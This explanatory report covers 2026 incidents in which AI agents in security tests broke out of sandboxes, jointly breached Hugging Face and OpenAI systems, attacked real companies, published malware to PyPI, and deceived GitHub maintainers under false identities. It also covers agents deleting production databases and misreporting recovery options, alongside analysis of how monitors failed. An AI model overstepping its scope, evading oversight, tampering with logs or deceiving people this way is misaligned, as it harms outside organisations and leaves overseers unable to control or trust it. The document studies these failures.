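The agents went from running code on one server process to having high-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. In total, they ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live systems. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, copied data from private datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never became part of Hugging Face's software.

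About 700 agents took part. After one showed that agents could get confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds dropped other projects to join in, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board. About 95% of the participants ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, although OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

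Hugging Face's engineers recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days, but most of the work fell within a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

The attack had already weakened when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it. It is therefore unclear how much further the attack would have gone, or how well Hugging Face would have coped, if all the agents had kept running.

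### How the two companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The company had already concluded that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack, according to the opening of its announcement, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had also replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement.

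Hugging Face had also used AI in its investigation, but safeguards on American models hindered the work. The Stack reported that the models could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI itself. These agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra. They regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

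This set off an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests about five and a half hours later. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so, and that both companies had been investigating the same intruder.

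OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It found one more version from the same family still running on 29 July.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, considers the week OpenAI spent unaware one of the main findings and calls its monitoring inadequate. OpenAI could easily have taken longer to find out, because the alert that led it to the answer came from the agents' attack on its own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

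### Why the agents attacked

Tasks that could not be solved as intended were an important cause. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of this gap may be because agents with easier tasks finished and left, but it is too large to ignore. A task that no model has solved could still be possible, although ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% cannot be solved with the intended vulnerability.

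OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and gave some agents far more capacity for reasoning than its products offer. An agent that gave up on an impossible task would have done no damage, but the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to test the limits of its sandbox and end up on the board.

Training had also rewarded some of the wrong behaviour. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI later found that both this kind of reward hacking and attempts to probe computer systems outside the task had become more common over the training runs behind the July attack.

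OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. It thinks they similarly generalised from this training and began to look for partners even when the tool was turned off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent was not supposed to share, rose sharply.

The test environment then allowed these habits to develop further. OpenAI had turned off its safety classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, which is reasonable in a hacking test but left the sandbox as the main protection. The shared login had helped agents build the first board in May, and even after OpenAI removed that login, the agents all still used the same package store.

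OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The exact combination may well have been rare, but the individual conditions were not. OpenAI itself says that it is hard to make sure every training task can be solved, that persistence is valuable, and that it trains agents to work together. A company that combines these conditions at scale should expect some agents to get stuck and look for help in places nobody intended.

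The two investigations disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The second explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents could calculate every flag before they attacked.

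Even so, the evidence does not rule out the first explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and other agents' records could be useful for either purpose.

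Both explanations rely heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. This text is better evidence of motive than an outsider's guess, but it may leave out things that influenced the model.

### How the group worked

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. OpenAI redacted part of its name, so Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects.

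PHASEONE[big] became the most prominent coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients delegated parts of their work in turn. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% would be large for a group that nobody had set up.

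The group had no single leader, however. An agent called JAN183411, the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, did much of the coordinating in that attack and assigned other agents to separate parts of it. PHASEONE[big] was not a main coordinator of the attack.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Sometimes this worked well, as when an agent waited for objections before taking over a job from an unresponsive owner, who later thanked it. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto of a riskier plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

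Some agents took part in experiments that could crash their systems or make their tasks impossible to finish. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and asked them to take part. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It ran the experiment after a second agent argued that the result would "save hundreds".

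Wijk and colleagues interpret many of these cases as willingness to help other agents, and the chains of thought support that reading. But several volunteers also believed they had already failed because they had seen a flag they had not earned, so they would have thought they had little to lose. One exception still had a very large budget and hesitated before agreeing to give it up.

It is hard to say how much organising helped the agents, because nobody has run the same agents without a message board. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But it never achieved its main goal of fooling the scorer during the period they studied, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

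Agents also used other agents' conduct to justify their own. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that outside systems were beyond its scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Occasionally, agents restrained one another instead. One agent wanted to email a real researcher to request access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. A third agent decided that activity aimed at Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it.

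No agent on the board told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI could give future agents a simple way to report problems, though agents uninterested in reporting would probably not use it.

### What the outside investigators could check

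Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI's offices three times, for a total of six days. For the first two visits, they had transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. They substantially revised their account after OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts for the third visit, some of which the team already had. To check whether the larger collection was missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the likely author in 99 cases, which is strong evidence that few important agents were missing.

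The investigation was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week of that period. They did not examine the early message boards in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July or how well the company responded. They also did not examine how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards work. The public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about all of these.

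OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. For example, it allowed them to print only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

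The investigators' heavy use of AI is probably a bigger weakness. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. These analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators warn that this may have made the conduct of the agents under study look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed.

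Tampering is another source of doubt. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says no attempt at tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

None of this puts the basic facts in doubt. The evidence from Hugging Face's own investigation matches OpenAI's account of the dates and how the attack developed. Claims about the agents' motives and how well they worked together are less certain because they depend most on the AI analysis.

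Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told the agents to use only the intended vulnerability. If so, the agents probably did not misunderstand the task, but outsiders cannot check the wording.

### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the incident is weaker evidence about its products than it seems, because the test lacked the protections that customers' agents have. It says its classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. It also reports that, in a new test, agents were less than 1% as likely to compromise outside systems when they used the scaffold and standing instructions from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI says a separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous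 actions in the runs it checked.

These results make it less likely that the same attack would start from an ordinary customer's account, but they are preliminary. OpenAI produced them after it knew what the agents had done, and safeguards usually look better against a known attack than a new one. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the claim, so nobody independent has confirmed it.

The point about classifiers is true, but it doesn't show whether a classifier would flag an agent that started hacking during a harmless task, as the agent with the spreadsheet did in May. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a working classifier should flag the test itself.

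A hundredfold reduction is impressive, but it is harder to interpret when agents work in groups. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, seven of the 700 would have remained. They might have achieved very little, since the group relied on shared discoveries. But just one agent started the main board, and one found the Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had continued the tests despite earlier warnings. An internal team saw the message board in May, and an alert led staff to it again on 27 June. OpenAI seems to accept that a faster alert helps only if somebody acts on it, because responders must now pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

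California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). On this view, what the product safeguards would have done hardly matters, because the company decided to run the test without them. There is also a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

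OpenAI's claim is plausible for its products but does not address the main criticism. Companies will keep testing powerful models with some safeguards off, because they need to know what the models can do. The test environment therefore has to be safe without the protections that customers' agents have.

### Changes at OpenAI and legal action

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment involved and now runs high-risk model code in more strongly isolated virtual machines. It is extending automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing, and building tools that can quickly stop a whole class of tests. It is also training models to resist instructions from unverified sources. These steps address the July failures fairly directly, but OpenAI has not yet published results showing how well they work together.

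Other companies also benefited from the incident. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes for Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Every customer that installs the update gets the fixes.

In August, the Iowa Attorney General led a group of states that demanded answers from OpenAI and argued that the company posed an imminent risk of substantial harm. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the number of states at 15.

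California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

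Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and the rate of such incidents can't be calculated because the total number of tests isn't given.

California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The other remedies could matter more. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes to how the company operates, which Engadget reports would include monitoring systems and secure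 test environments.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. His point has some merit, because Anthropic and AISI have also disclosed agents that acted against real targets during tests. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because that claim depends on what the company said about its own precautions. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the 31-page complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing its technology without adequate safeguards. The company's internal records from May to July will probably be central to that accusation. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either claim.

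## Agents that attacked real targets in other safety tests

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Five days after publication, AISI disclosed that agents in its tests had tried to deceive real people.

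### Claude's break-ins

All the affected runs were capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, a security-testing firm. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

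The first search also missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers all four incidents, which involved seven runs, and corrects parts of the July account.

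Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs. Its task was to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application, but a real company had almost the same name. After failing against the intended target, the model found the real company's website and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address (433 by its count), read chat histories and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

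Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install code, because it expected the fictional company to install the package. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and even looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for an hour or less, and fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes these systems all belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that firm's live database.

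Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

A test environment automatically shut down the machine that an internal research model was targeting after 24 hours. The model ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica, and scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets. It broke into one company's systems, then recognised the company's name, decided that the company was out of scope, and stopped.

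The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the task eight times, but a configuration error kept the command for doing so from working. It then took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information, stopping only when it ran out of computing budget.

In July, Anthropic pointed out that the newest of the first three models was the one that stopped, which would fit a trend towards better behaviour, but it warned against concluding much from three cases. That caution was justified, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the point at which the research model had recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, there would be a 57% chance that it was still attacking after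 100. Anthropic notes that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might never have stopped.

A working way to quit might have prevented two of the four incidents. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

### Irregular's explanation

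Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to anyone, but in this case they missed a little-known website. Models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the site. OpenAI (2026) says its model broke in using a basic flaw, then operated the site with credentials it had found.

Irregular argues that the incident provides little evidence about any particular model, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. This is a good argument about the models' abilities but a weaker one about their behaviour, because the poor protection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising real users' data.

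The companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions included the internal addresses where the models should find the target, while Anthropic says the instructions did not state which systems were in scope. Both could be true, since telling an agent where its target is does not rule out other systems.

### AISI's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges, using seven models. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

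The most serious actions came from one Mythos 5 run. Willison (2026), summarising AISI's technical paper, says the agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code, then used a second false identity to endorse the change. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report.

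A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. Someone also warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied this and, under its second identity, claimed to have checked the code. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to delay the second comment so that the two would not look coordinated. A maintainer refused to approve the change.

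AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says several cases came close to causing it because vigilant people, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agent. The member of the public could have run the code on an ordinary computer, and a busier maintainer might have trusted the second reviewer.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and now plans to add it.

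One agent also left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found the messages and used the accounts. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that one agent wrote rules asking the others to share solutions and be careful with a service's rate limit. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack had shared messages on OpenAI's server, but these agents used a public website, so separating the test machines from AISI's other systems could not prevent them from communicating.

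OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. In its other unsanctioned action, the model exposed a server containing exploit code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and nobody has found evidence that an outside system contacted it. AISI's count of 19 still includes this exposure alongside the attempts to deceive the maintainers, so the total is a poor measure of severity.

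The agents misbehaved partly because AISI had misconfigured some runs, which led them to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But they also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering or explained how they could use the internet. Breaking the rules does not seem to have helped, since Mythos 5 did not solve the challenge in any run where it broke them, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

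### How often it happened

The percentages and intervals in this table are calculated from AISI's counts. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
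| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, that calculation and the intervals both assume that the runs were independent. Agents in later runs used accounts left by earlier ones, so one agent's misconduct could make the next agent's more likely, and the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Dividing 17 actions by 43 runs would be even more misleading, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort.

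Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, or 0.004%. AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times as high, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI counted any action outside the test's scope. Anthropic's total also includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many had an open connection. The rate among runs with both an open connection and a task the model could not finish may be far higher. The fourth incident cannot simply be added to the six runs, because it came from transcripts that the first search had missed.

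None of these rates can be applied to ordinary use, because the testers did things that most users don't. They asked the agents to hack something, turned off safeguards that customers' agents have, and let them work for a long time, between about 10 and 34 hours in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents, but the instructions to hack would probably have been enough to trigger the classifiers. The same probably applies to OpenAI's similar claim about ExploitGym.

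In Anthropic's later experiments, the rate depended heavily on the test. Anthropic built simulated hacking tasks that could not be solved within the permitted scope, then had an automated tester try to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In simulated programming and data tasks that agents could not finish without testing the limits of their sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results can be used to compare models under the same conditions, and they suggest that the problem is not confined to hacking, but they do not estimate how often a customer's agent will attack someone.

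### Did the models think the targets were simulated?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), reasoning that the models believed they were attacking a simulation. In September it withdrew this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The correction makes Anthropic's models look worse, which is a reason to take it seriously.

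A mistaken belief in a simulation could explain at most two of the seven runs. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. The Opus models instead assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise. When Anthropic paused the Opus 4.7 run and asked the model whether it had permission to enter the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

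Anthropic also edited the records of the runs and replayed them to see what would change the models' behaviour. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which took action against it in about 69% of replays without the evidence and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, clearer rules about scope would probably have prevented the attack.

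The research model's behavior seems to have depended much more on whether it thought the target was real. It stopped in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. But the model had formed its belief in a biased way. Another copy of the model, shown the same observations one at a time, judged 66% of them to be signs of the real internet, while the original had judged only 31% that way.

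Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of what it had seen to be evidence of a real system, but during the attack it clearly drew that conclusion from only about 1%. Anthropic also replayed the attack, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the harmful step about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. This suggests that believing it was in a simulation was not its main reason for going ahead.

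Telling Mythos 5 explicitly that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route to publish the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of AISI's case on 23 October, including Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In that case, by contrast, AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The model often acknowledged that it might cause harm and then proceeded.

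Momentum may explain the difference. In replays of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder of the task's scope, but only 40% of the time when the reminder had come three turns earlier. Kumari also reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Those models were continuing from a record of Mythos 5's actions, so the comparison shows how they would respond to that situation, not how often they would get into it.

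If a model attacks a real target because it sincerely and reasonably believes the target is simulated, developers can do a lot to prevent such attacks by isolating their tests and describing them accurately. This mistake should also be rarer in ordinary use, where nobody tells the agent that everything is simulated. But it could still happen, because models do much of their training in simulations and, as Anthropic suggests, may assume they are in one when unsure.

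If a model believes it is in a simulation because that belief lets it finish the task, accurate information will help less, and developers have to change how they train it. Anthropic prepared training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It left them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8, while the released version averaged 4.1.

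The most worrying possibility is that a model writes that its target is simulated without believing it. There is weak evidence that Mythos 5 did this. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise, and tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes detected signs that it believed the internet was real while it wrote the opposite. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive. If models do write such claims without believing them, their written reasoning is a poor guide to their motives, which would also weaken the conclusions about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would also matter for monitoring, because one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real and so would probably have missed the PyPI attack.

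The best-supported reading is that Mythos 5's stated belief was more a justification for continuing than the reason it continued. Researchers will find it hard to settle this with more simulated tests, because in every simulated hacking run where one of Anthropic's models did something severely harmful, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

### Outside reviews and later disclosures

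Anthropic carried out most of this analysis itself, using AI models to classify many of the results. In September it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its incident.

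A different METR review, published on 20 October, is easy to confuse with that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The review is therefore not an independent check of the seven runs. METR has since gained greater access to Anthropic's systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

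The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, as well as access documents. METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report, including agents that escaped sandboxes, made up results or tried to cover their tracks. The behaviour was therefore known before the summer's attacks, though the harm to outsiders drew much more attention to it.

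More cases have come out since August. Kumari mentions a similar one involving Meta's Muse Spark model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI did not disclose the hijackings until Reuters made them public. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was collecting transcripts for METR, so the number of publicly known incidents is a minimum.

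## Damage by agents in everyday use

Most people who run agents use them for programming or office work and never ask them to hack anything. Some of these agents have still done damage, usually by deleting data. In nearly every well-documented case, a single agent caused the damage. Agents belonging to many people interacted on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but there is little evidence that the interaction itself harmed anyone.

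### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, who runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database.

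The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin says the rollback worked, while Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, and a less persistent user might have given up on recoverable data.

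Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds a business's live records. The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the software did not enforce it. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

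### PocketOS and Railway

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account of the deletion, which took nine seconds. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a programming tool, and it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

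The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to his entire Railway account. The volume held the production database and its backups, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation.

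The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, and on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). The lasting harm was therefore the outage and the emergency work, though Crane's widely read first account still describes months of lost bookings.

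Railway gives its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that Railway did not let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both accept that this token had far more access than its purpose required. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

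That interface was dangerous even without AI. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help recovering data lost on 13 April, and a Railway employee explains that deletions through the interface are immediate and permanent. Nobody in the thread mentions an agent. A person or an ordinary script could have made the same mistake, although a person would probably have been less likely to look for a token in an unrelated file.

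When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Because the agent wrote this afterwards, it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, though Crane treats it as a confession. The agent quoted two rules that it said it had broken. One was never to guess. The other covered only destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not strictly apply to deleting a storage volume. Crane argues more convincingly that written instructions cannot be the only protection, and that the systems agents connect to have to enforce limits themselves.

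### Other deletions in 2026

The evidence for most of the other cases is thinner.

| Month | Access and instructions | What disappeared | What people recovered | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | A researcher's Gmail account; she told the agent to stop | Hundreds of emails, some deleted and some archived | Not reported | Press reports |
| July | A live database that the agent mistook for a test one | The database | Part of it, from backups | A press report |
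| September | A developer's files; work on copies and leave the originals alone | 48,218 live files and the project's Git history | Nothing reported | A Reddit post, since deleted |
| October | A television production server; instructions unknown | The finished edit of a season | The raw footage survived, but not the edit | A newspaper's sources; the broadcaster disputes the cause |
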